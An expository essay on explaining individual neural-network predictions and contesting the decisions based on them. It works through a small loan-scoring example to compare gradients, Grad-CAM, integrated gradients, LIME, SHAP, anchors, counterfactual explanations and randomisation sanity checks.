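# Explaining single predictions of neural networks and contesting the decisions based on them

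## What it means to justify one prediction

A neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers into a score or a label through many simple arithmetic steps. Banks use networks to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to judge whether a scan shows disease. A prediction is the network's output for one input, and a decision is what an organisation does to a person based on that prediction, such as refusing the loan.

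Researchers in explainable AI try to explain why a network produced a particular prediction. Part of the field's purpose, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) recall in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, was to give some power back to people who face an unfavourable decision. It isn't obvious which explanation such a person needs, because "why did I get this result?" can mean several things, and a complete answer to one of them may be useless for another.

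### How a network produces a score

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and one more fixed number, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, sum), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the data about the person, each later layer takes in the results of the layer before, and the last one produces the score. Units between the data and the score are called hidden units.

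Developers usually start a network's weights at random values and run the network on many past cases with known outcomes. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. The developers then measure accuracy on cases they kept out of the training. Each weight has its final value because that value helped to reduce the error. Nothing in the procedure makes a weight stand for a consideration that a loan officer or a doctor would recognise, or track causes rather than mere regularities in the data.

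A person can inspect the inside of a neural network and still learn very little from it. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, this is because there are too many operations for anyone to survey, and each one is too low-level to correspond to a human concept, so it has no meaning to read off. Vaassen (2022) points out in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that institutions may also fail to disclose how their systems work, and that the people entitled to an explanation may lack the expertise to follow it.

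### The loan example

A network small enough to write on one line has none of these obstacles. Suppose a bank has trained one that uses three facts about an applicant: monthly income in thousands of euros, debt in thousands of euros, and years at the current address.

score = 4 − max(0, 3 − income) − 2 × max(0, debt − years at address)

The two max terms are the network's two hidden units. The bank refuses everyone whose score is below 0. One applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 3, and has lived at her address for 1 year. For her, the first hidden unit gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the second gives 3 − 1 = 2, so her score is 4 − 1 − 4 = −1, and the bank refuses her.

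Anyone who has read that line knows every weight in the network and how it treats applicants in general. No one can score above 4. Income beyond 3,000 euros a month makes no difference, and each thousand below that lowers the score by one point. Debt makes no difference until the number of thousands owed exceeds the number of years at the address, and each thousand above that lowers the score by two points. Together with the bank's training data and accuracy figures, that line provides global transparency, which means knowledge of the model as a whole.

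The arithmetic only partly answers the narrower question of what made the network give this applicant −1. She lost one point through her income and four through the second hidden unit, but that unit combines debt with years at the address, and the arithmetic doesn't divide the four points between them. Either lowering her debt from 3 to 1 or raising her years at the address from 1 to 3 would have restored all four. If each fact is credited with the difference it makes alone, the two together account for eight points, though she lost only four. Attribution methods, which give each input a number for its share in the prediction, have to adopt some convention for such cases, and different conventions give different shares. Large networks present a more serious problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, for sufficiently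 complex models, several popular kinds of explanation add nothing to what the prediction alone reveals about the model's behaviour.

The applicant probably cares most about whether −1 is right for her, which depends on whether she would have repaid the loan. The formula cannot settle this, because the network has no input for some relevant facts. She may have a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month, or she may have moved a year ago after fifteen years in the same house. The bank's accuracy figures don't help much either. If nine in ten predictions come true in its tests, that describes applicants as a group, and her prediction may be one of those that are wrong. If the bank refuses the loan, it also never observes the repayment that could have proved the prediction wrong.

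An individual justification would have to fill this gap by showing that the output is right for this person, or at least well supported. It can exist without the other two kinds of knowledge. For example, a biopsy may settle whether a network was right about a tumour even if the network's weights remain a trade secret. The question of whether an output is right is easy to overlook, as a well-known scheme by the philosopher Kathleen Creel shows. She distinguishes knowledge of the rules that link inputs to outputs, of how the code carries them out, and of how one particular run produced its result. All three concern how the program works. A person could have all three, as any reader of the loan formula does, and still not know whether the bank should have lent.

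### Prediction and decision, recourse and contesting

The network gives the applicant a score of −1, and the bank then refuses her the loan because her score is below its cutoff of 0. If the bank had set the cutoff at −2, the network would have made the same prediction and she would have her loan. Where the cutoff should be depends on how the bank weighs a default against a lost customer, which data about applicants cannot settle by itself.

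Freiesleben and colleagues use this step to separate two senses in which a decision can be correct. They call it normatively correct if it matches the fact that the decision maker wanted to know. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and this person would have repaid, so lending to her would have been normatively correct. This means only that the decision fits the bank's own aim, not that it is morally right. They call a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the bank's chosen level of risk and the true probability of repayment for people with her features. The bank knows neither whether she would repay nor the true probability, so it relies on a model's estimate from the data it has on file, and either the model or the data can be wrong.

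The two senses can diverge widely. Suppose that sixty of every hundred people with exactly her income, debt and time at the address would repay, and that the bank lends only where the chance is above 80 per cent. Refusing all hundred is epistemically correct, since the model has made no mistake and the data are in order, yet the refusal is normatively wrong for the sixty who would repay. A decision needs to be assessed in both senses, and an organisation that defends itself by pointing to its model has usually addressed only the epistemic one.

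A refused applicant can seek recourse or contest the decision. Seeking recourse means taking the refusal as given and changing her own circumstances to get a better decision next time. In the loan example, she could reach a score of 0 by earning 1,000 euros more a month, paying off 500 euros of debt, or staying at the same address for another six months. Contesting means arguing that the decision was wrong and that the bank should reverse it. If the file still lists a loan of 1,000 euros that she has paid off, her true debt is 2, her true score is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, and the bank's own rule entitled her to the money.

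Advice on how to get a better decision later, known as recourse, is a poor substitute for advice on how to contest the current one. If a loan applicant would have repaid today, telling her to wait six months delays her loan and leaves the mistake uncorrected. Research has nevertheless concentrated on recourse. Freiesleben and colleagues attribute this partly to decision makers having little incentive to provide material for a challenge, and more fundamentally to the lack of a clear definition of what contesting requires. They propose using evidence such as wrong data, relevant facts that the model left out, and disagreement among equally good models.

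### Does anyone owe her a justification?

Some philosophers deny that a system needs to explain its predictions, and their best case comes from medicine. Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain after decades of use. Evidence that patients got better justified the prescriptions. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory held that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, and a series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London argues that when causes are this poorly understood, a hospital that gives up accuracy to get a model it can interpret will miss diseases it could have found.

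In exchange, his position requires developers to test a system on data from several settings and run it against standard care in prospective trials, and regulators to confine it to the exact task for which it passed. A much-discussed case shows why the last condition matters. A network that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma below the general population. The ranking was accurate under existing practice, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. Using it to decide who could safely go without that care would have been disastrous.

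Buijsman reads arguments of this kind as the view that a procedure is fair if it leads to the right outcome often enough, just as a trial can be fair although courts sometimes convict the innocent. He objects that an accurate model may not meet even this standard. The outcome that affects patients and applicants is the final decision, and in high-risk settings a person usually makes that decision with the model's advice. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews scored 55.5 per cent on their own and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, largely because they kept their first answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort with the better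 system.

These results show that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. They do not show that explanations would fix this, and Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available mostly would not. He therefore concludes only that the decision, rather than the system, has to be explainable, and that people may use an opaque system in a supporting role as long as they can give reasons for the decision that do not depend on the system.

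London's examples also leave out a difference between the hospital and the bank. A patient and her doctor want the same thing from a diagnosis, but a bank can be content with a policy that turns away sixty people who would have repaid. Accuracy figures that satisfy the bank may therefore not be enough for the applicants it rejects.

Vredenburgh (2022) makes the fullest argument on the other side in *The Right to Explanation*. She starts from institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and that hold power over their prospects. One of her cases is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. Some lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why. She argues that people in this position have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision makers to account for mistakes.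 Planning for future decisions corresponds roughly to recourse and requires causal knowledge, for instance about what generally leads people to repay their loans. Holding decision makers to account for past decisions corresponds to contesting and requires a statement of the rule and the reasons for thinking it appropriate.

Vredenburgh uses the story of Kyle Behm to explain why evidence of a mistake would not be enough. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no one to point this out, and unless they are told what the test is supposed to measure and why that matters for the job, they cannot see that there is anything to object to.

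Yet she asks for a high-level description of the rules, with free expert help in using it, rather than a history of each output, which she considers too burdensome to require as a general rule. Her main example is an Australian system that sent out notices of welfare debt. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights, so people with seasonal work seemed to have earned money in periods when they had earned none. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct their own notices without an account of the individual calculation.

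The example is a good one, but it depends on the rule being crude and the recipients knowing their own earnings. The loan applicant is in the same position if the bank has the wrong figure for her debt. If the data are right but the rule fits her badly, she can see from the rule what she would have to rebut, but knowing the rule doesn't give her any grounds for rebutting it.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. How rare they are is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer as long as most people who are refused never learn enough to tell whether theirs is one of them. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object for a different reason. They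 argue that an explanation that serves self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checking, and that both demands conflict with accuracy when the criteria of a good decision have to be discovered in the process. They would therefore ground a duty to explain in legality, fairness and trust. Their objection has less force against lending, where the criterion, repayment, is known in advance.

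### The charge of a double standard

Another objection is that people demand a kind of explanation from machines that they never demand from each other. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons after deciding. A judge may settle on the outcome that seems fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity, and Zerilli and colleagues see no good reason to demand the equivalent from a network. They do favour some right to an explanation, but at the level of ordinary practical reasons. According to Young's (2022) report for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the unequal demand persists because people wrongly believe that they understand how other people decide.

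In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that humans are just as opaque as neural networks but denies that this makes the cases equal. Human opacity is much the same from person to person and leads to prejudices that others have learned to expect, whereas networks trained on different data for different purposes may go wrong in ways nobody has seen before. This seems right, but it supports testing networks more closely at least as much as it supports explaining each output.

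The charge is strongest against a demand to know how a decider actually reached a decision, which humans mostly cannot meet, and much weaker against a demand for individual justification. A loan officer may turn down an applicant because he dislikes her, perhaps without being aware of it. But if he has to write that her debt is too high, she can bring a bank statement that shows otherwise, and his manager can overrule him whatever his motives were. Such a reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe anyone's thinking. If the applicant is given only a score of −1, she has nothing to rebut until someone at the bank gives a reason of this kind for it and is prepared to defend that reason.

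## Producing an explanation of one prediction

The refused applicant has a score of −1 and no reason for it. Several standard methods can produce an explanation she could read. They all use a separate program to examine a finished network. The program runs the network on chosen inputs, or calculates how its score responds to small changes, and then explains the one output. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. The best-known methods appeared between 2013 and 2018, and in November 2026 Günther and colleagues still described post-hoc methods as the most prominent way to obtain an explanation.

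Most methods for explaining a single prediction are attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the prediction. Others return a rule, or an altered version of the person's data that would have led to a different result. All of these methods leave some choices to the user, and in the loan example those choices determine which of the applicant's three facts looks like the main reason for the refusal.

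### Gradients and heat maps

The simplest attribution measures how fast the score changes when one input changes very slightly. This rate is the derivative of the score with respect to that input, and the list of these rates for all inputs is the gradient. The applicant has an income of 2, a debt of 3 and 1 year at her address. At these values, the gradient is +1 for income, −2 for debt and +2 for years.

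The gradient takes little computation, only a single backward pass through the network like those used in training, and nobody has to decide whom to compare her with. But its numbers depend on the units. If the bank recorded residence in months, the figure of 2 would shrink to 1/6, although the network would treat her exactly as before. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to a person's facts. A typical approved customer has an income of 4, a debt of 2 and 3 years at the address. She has the top score of 4, and her gradient is zero for all three facts because small changes to them don't affect her score. Anyone who read the gradient as a list of reasons would wrongly conclude that neither her income nor her long residence had helped her.

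In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to images. They took the score for one class, such as "dog", calculated its derivative with respect to each pixel, and displayed the results as a map whose bright spots mark the pixels the score is most sensitive to. They used the size of each derivative without its sign, so the map shows where a change would affect the score but not whether it would raise or lower it.

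Pixel maps of this kind can look nearly identical whichever class one picks, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, pointed out. Their own method works at a coarser level. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, slides many small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM uses the grids from the last such layer, where the filters respond to parts of objects and the grid still preserves their location. It needs two formulas:

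weight of a filter = average, over all places in its grid, of ∂(class score)/∂(grid value)

heat at a place = max(0, sum over all filters of weight × grid value)

The program then stretches the result over the original image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 places. On a chest X-ray 40 centimetres across, each place would be nearly 3 centimetres wide, which is larger than many nodules a radiologist looks for. Replacing negative sums with zero also hides evidence against the class. Suppose one filter has weight 0.5 and value 4 at some place, and another has weight −1 and value 3. The weighted sum is −1, which becomes 0, so the map is as blank there as it is where no filter responded.

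Users of Grad-CAM choose the class and the layer, and the maps separate classes less well at earlier layers. Producing a map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and doesn't require retraining the network. A doctor can take in the map at a glance. Grad-CAM remains a common choice in research on medical images, and some radiology products show a heat map beside the finding, though this doesn't settle how far doctors should rely on one. The method doesn't help the loan applicant, because the three facts about the applicant have no spatial location.

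### Integrated gradients

A gradient can miss the facts that matter because it looks at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up gradients along a whole route. The user first picks a reference point, an input with which to compare the person (often called a baseline). The program moves in a straight line from the reference point r to the person's data x, changing all inputs together, and collects the gradient on the way:

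share of input i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point r + α(x − r) dα

Here f is the network's score and α runs from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the person. With the approved customer as the reference point, the score falls from 4 to the applicant's −1, so the shares must add up to −5. Between the two, income falls from 4 to 2. It affects the score, with a gradient of 1, only after it drops below 3 at the halfway point, so its share is −2 × 1 × 1/2 = −1. Debt rises from 2 to 3 while years fall from 3 to 1. Debt exceeds years after a third of the way, so their gradients of −2 and +2 apply for the remaining two thirds. Debt's share is 1 × (−2) × 2/3 = −4/3, and the share for years is −2 × 2 × 2/3 = −8/3, which makes short residence the main reason for the lower score under this choice of reference point.

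The shares always add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to check the arithmetic by adding up the shares, and to use more steps if the total is off. For the loan applicant, five steps give a total of −6, and 25 steps give −5.12.

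Another advantage of the method is that it always gives the same shares to two networks with the same output for every input, however differently they were built. Some earlier methods do not. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their choice of route was the only one with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide four new sets of conditions that single out the method within a class of methods. The new conditions are useful, but conditions of this kind take the reference point as given.

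For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference point that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as an all-black picture. They used this reference point to examine a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The shares clustered on what seemed to be lesions in the retina, positive at the edges and negative inside. However, a pixel that is black in the scan equals its reference value, so the formula gives it a share of zero even if the network relies on that darkness.

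A loan application has no obvious equivalent of a black picture. A form filled with zeros describes somebody with no income and no debt who has just moved, and the network gives this person a score of 1, which is enough for a loan. Measured against that form, the applicant's shares are +2 for income, −6 for debt and +2 for years at her address, so her low income and short residence now count in her favour.

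### LIME

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, only needs permission to run it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and obtains the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model g to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and gives more importance to copies that resemble the original:

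minimise the sum over copies z of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a measure of distance. The user sets σ, which determines how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, and K, the maximum number of features in the explanation. The weights in g are the explanation.

Suppose the copies of the loan applicant have slightly different incomes, debts and years. Close to her, the network is exactly a weighted sum, so a small σ recovers the gradient of +1, −2 and +2. A large σ includes copies with incomes above 3, for which extra income makes no difference. If the copies' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and all copies count equally, the weight for income falls to 0.84. If all three facts vary equally among the copies, setting K = 2 removes income from the explanation altogether. With K = 1, the explanation includes only debt or only years. Their weights are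 the same size, so which one appears depends on the random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on LIME, examines this kind of uncertainty, which a single list of weights doesn't show.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction by an image network took around 10 minutes. Computers have become faster, but the method still has to run the model thousands of times. Its advantage is that it can explain any model in terms that a reader knows, such as words, even if the model works on data that people can't read.

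LIME has also revealed real faults in classifiers. One classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion; 99 per cent of the training posts that contained "Posting" were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this can repair the data. Freiesleben and colleagues still treated LIME as a standard method in 2026.

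### Shapley values and SHAP

None of this determines how to divide the four points that the applicant lost through debt and years together. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Applied to a prediction, the rule starts from the reference point, replaces its facts with the applicant's one at a time, and credits each fact with the resulting change in the prediction. These changes depend on the order of replacement, so the rule averages each fact's credit over all orders.

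With the approved customer as the reference point, income costs one point in every order. Debt and years behave differently:

| Order of replacement | Change from debt | Change from years |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then years | 0 | −4 |
| Years first, then debt | −2 | −2 |
| Average | −1 | −3 |

The Shapley values are therefore −1 for income, −1 for debt and −3 for years. Integrated gradients gave −1, −4/3 and −8/3 because it changes all the facts together, while the Shapley method changes them one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement on another small function and admitted that preferring either answer was somewhat subjective.

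The general formula for d facts is

share of fact i = sum over S of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S ranges over every group of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference point's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee built the SHAP method on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all approximate the model by a sum of shares, and they proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing fact must get no share, and a fact's share must not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a good argument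 for SHAP, and the best one, but the theorem doesn't define v(S) when a fact is missing. Somebody has to choose a definition, because a network cannot run with an empty field.

Exact calculation requires the score for every combination of facts. Three facts have 8 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for any model, runs only a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does. It weights the combinations so that the fit yields Shapley values. Their Deep SHAP is faster but works only for networks. It passes shares of the score backwards from layer to layer and relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the inputs are independent.

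Financial firms often need an answer within milliseconds, so Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained a second model to predict the Shapley values directly. This fast model picked the same top feature as the slow calculation about 90 per cent of the time for the best variants of SHAP, but only 53 per cent for the worst. The researchers call Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as a bank's credit files). Part of their study ran inside a real fraud-review system, where analysts saw a risk score, a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons that the program derived from those values.

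### Compared with whom?

We can instead compare the applicant with a typical applicant in their twenties, who has an income of 3, a debt of 1 and 1 year at their address. This person also scores 4, so there are again −5 points to distribute. Income gets −1, debt gets −4, and years get 0, because both people moved a year ago. Debt is now the main reason, and short residence is no longer a reason. The network, the applicant and her score have not changed, and both calculations are correct and exact.

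One set of numbers explains why she scored lower than an established customer, and the other explains why she scored lower than other young applicants. The bank normally chooses the comparison. If it would rather discuss debt than defend a rule that penalises people who have recently moved, it can use other young applicants as the reference point without saying anything false.

In practice, SHAP rarely uses a single reference person. It usually averages over a sample of people, often from the training data. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that, for the common versions of the method, the result is the average of the explanations computed separately for each reference person. If the bank's sample consisted of the approved customer and the young applicant, the shares would be −1, −2.5 and −1.5, which are not correct for either comparison.

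Positive and negative shares can also cancel in an average. The applicant's income has a share of +1 when she is compared with somebody whose income is 1, and −1 when the other person's income is 3, so a sample of those two people would make her income look irrelevant. Merrick and Taly found this in a model that predicted bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had a tiny average share, yet it had the largest share in over 60 per cent of the single comparisons. A small sample also adds noise. With 100 reference points, their 95 per cent confidence interval for the hour's average share ran from −36 to 15.

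They recommend choosing a reference group that suits the question, and they tried this on a loan. A model trained on data from the American lender Lending Club gave a high-income borrower a risk score of 0.28, too high for approval. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the shares of credit score, income and debt relative to income were all 0.00 after rounding. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, they rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts had the largest share both times, but a borrower who saw only the first list would have believed that the other three facts had played no part. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes another option, sorting people into clusters and comparing each person with a suitable cluster. The recipient needs to know which reference was used, because an attribution has no definite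 meaning without it. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) includes much the same requirement.

This advice is logically sound, but there is little evidence so far that it helps the people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight variants of SHAP on 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. Participants found some variants confusing, including one that used an all-zero reference point and the one closest to Merrick and Taly's proposal, which compares a case with others that received a particular output. No variant made participants' decisions more accurate than showing no explanation did, but several made participants more confident.

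When facts are correlated in the data, there is a further choice about how to fill in the missing ones. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman, whether or not they can lift. In the firm's data, all good lifters are men. To explain why the model recommended a man who lifts well, one can fill in a missing fact from people who share his known facts, as the original definition of SHAP prescribes. Being male and lifting well then get 0.05 each, although the model ignores lifting. If one instead fills in missing facts from all applicants, being male gets 0.10 and lifting gets nothing, which correctly describes what the model does. Günther and colleagues report that this second version is widely used. However, it mixes facts from different people and may run the model on combinations that never occur in reality, where the model's output may be erratic.

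The shares also depend on which output is explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature can differ between explanations of a probability and of the resulting yes-or-no decision. In the loan example, replacing the approved customer's facts with the applicant's leads to a refusal only when all three are replaced, because replacing any two still leaves a score of at least 0. If the bank explains the refusal instead of the score, income, debt and years therefore each get exactly a third of the responsibility. The applicant asked why she was refused, so this is arguably the calculation she wanted, but it gives no main reason.

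### Anchors

A list of shares doesn't tell its reader how far it applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, illustrate the problem with film reviews. LIME may show that "not" contributed to a positive verdict on "This movie is not bad", and a reader could wrongly expect "not" to help in other reviews too. An anchor is a rule that states its own limits: whenever a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model almost always calls it positive. Formally, a rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies it and

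P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ τ

where f is the model's verdict, z is a randomly altered input, and τ is a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among rules that pass, they prefer those with the greatest coverage, meaning those that apply to the most inputs. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples inputs that satisfy the candidate rules, concentrates further sampling on the strongest contenders, and stops when it is confident that a rule has passed.

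For the loan applicant, the rule "debt of at least 3 and at most 1 year at the address" comes close to guaranteeing a refusal. People who satisfy it lose at least four points, so they cannot score above 0. Those with a debt of exactly 3, exactly 1 year at the address and an income of 3 or more score 0 and get the loan. If these exceptions make up less than 5 per cent of the sampled inputs that satisfy the rule, the rule is an anchor. If they are more common, the program has to add "income below 3", which removes the exceptions. Whether income appears among the reasons therefore depends on the population the program samples from.

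Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the method on Lending Club data. A credit score of 649 or lower was enough for their model to predict a bad loan. For one borrower, the rule for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between 5,400 and 10,000 dollars. In their user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people who saw weighted lists or no explanation.

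Finding an anchor requires a lot of sampling. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns in its guidance on anchors that the method divides continuous quantities such as income into bands with arbitrary edges. It also warns that the method may find no rule at all when the model is complicated or the threshold is strict. An anchor gives the facts that are enough to keep the applicant refused, which is of limited use if she wants to know what would get her the loan.

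### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person whose bank refused them a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have approved it on £45,000. They wanted to give people explanations they could act on without requiring companies to reveal how their models work. Later research on recourse builds on this idea.

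The calculation resembles training, except that the program leaves the weights alone and adjusts the person's data. It looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance from the person's real data. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. Any method that can train the network can usually do this as well, so the cost is modest. Searches from different starting points may end at different answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest using these as a set of alternatives.

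Besides the three changes already mentioned (an income of 3, a debt of 2.5 or 1.5 years at the address), many mixtures would also bring the loan applicant's score to exactly 0. The network's formula treats all of these answers alike, so nothing in it makes one better than another. The choice comes from the definition of distance:

| How the user measures distance | Nearest accepted applicant |
|---|---|
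| Sum of the changes, time in years | Debt 2.5, or 1.5 years, or a mixture of the two |
| Sum of the changes, time in months | Debt 2.5 |
| Straight-line distance, time in years | Income 2.11, debt 2.78 and 1.22 years |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its typical spread (3 for income, 1 for debt, 1 for years) | Income 3 |

Wachter and colleagues favour the last kind of measure. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the middle value, so that the choice of units doesn't affect the result. Simply adding up the scaled changes tends to produce answers that change only one or two facts.

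Their experiment shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a small network to predict the first-year grades of American law students from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With straight-line distance, one student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, although grades normally stop at about 4. With the measure they recommend, the same student needed only a better exam score. For some Black students, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have proved that race had no effect, because each counterfactual shows only some of the facts that affect the prediction.

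The method also assumes that one fact can change while the others stay the same. If the applicant raises her income to 3 by taking a job in another city, her years at the address fall to 0 and her score drops to −2. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification because a reliable model of how people's circumstances affect each other is hard to build, and because a person checking her file for mistakes doesn't need one. Images pose a harder problem because a change too small to see can alter a network's output, so the nearest counterfactual to a scan may look identical to the scan.

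For these reasons, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. A bank that prints only one on its refusal letter must choose whether to tell the applicant to earn more, pay off 500 euros or wait six months. Any of these would change the network's decision, but each gives her a different idea of what was wrong with her application.

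## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Some explanations are easy to check. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of 2,500 euros, anyone who can run the network can enter 2.5 instead of 3 and see whether the score is 0. An attribution can't be checked this way, because no run of the network returns "−3 for years at the address". *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody would need to estimate importance if the true values were available.

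Checking that the shares add up catches arithmetic errors but little else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that any method designed to make the shares add up passes trivially. Both of the loan applicant's lists of Shapley values pass, even though their main reasons differ.

Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. These tests are much better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones, so a reviewer can start with the crudest test and stop as soon as the explanation clearly fails one.

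### Randomise the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation of the network should change if a reviewer replaces them with random numbers. Suppose the bank had listed the facts on which the applicant differs most from its average customer. The list would look like a set of reasons, but it would stay the same however the weights changed, because the bank didn't use them to produce it.

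Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared each new heat map with the original. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed practically the same even after every layer had been randomised. The Guided Backprop maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network. Such a map can look convincing because the edges in a photograph often belong to the object in it.

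A second version of the test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have described a link between scans and diagnoses.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative shares stopped resembling the original almost at once. With a black reference point, the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself, so the outline appears whatever the gradients are. A viewer who sees only the size of the shares may mistake the outline for something the network learned.

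Later work has weakened the case against Guided Backprop. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to the digit, and a good method would then produce similar maps for both. They built tasks with more than one object, such as a digit beside a shape, where only one object determined the answer. On these tasks, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original test and found that every method that doesn't modify the gradients responded to randomisation.

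Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add that the test gives noise high scores. A method that drew new random speckle each time would get an excellent score, because two unrelated speckle patterns have almost no similarity. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation.

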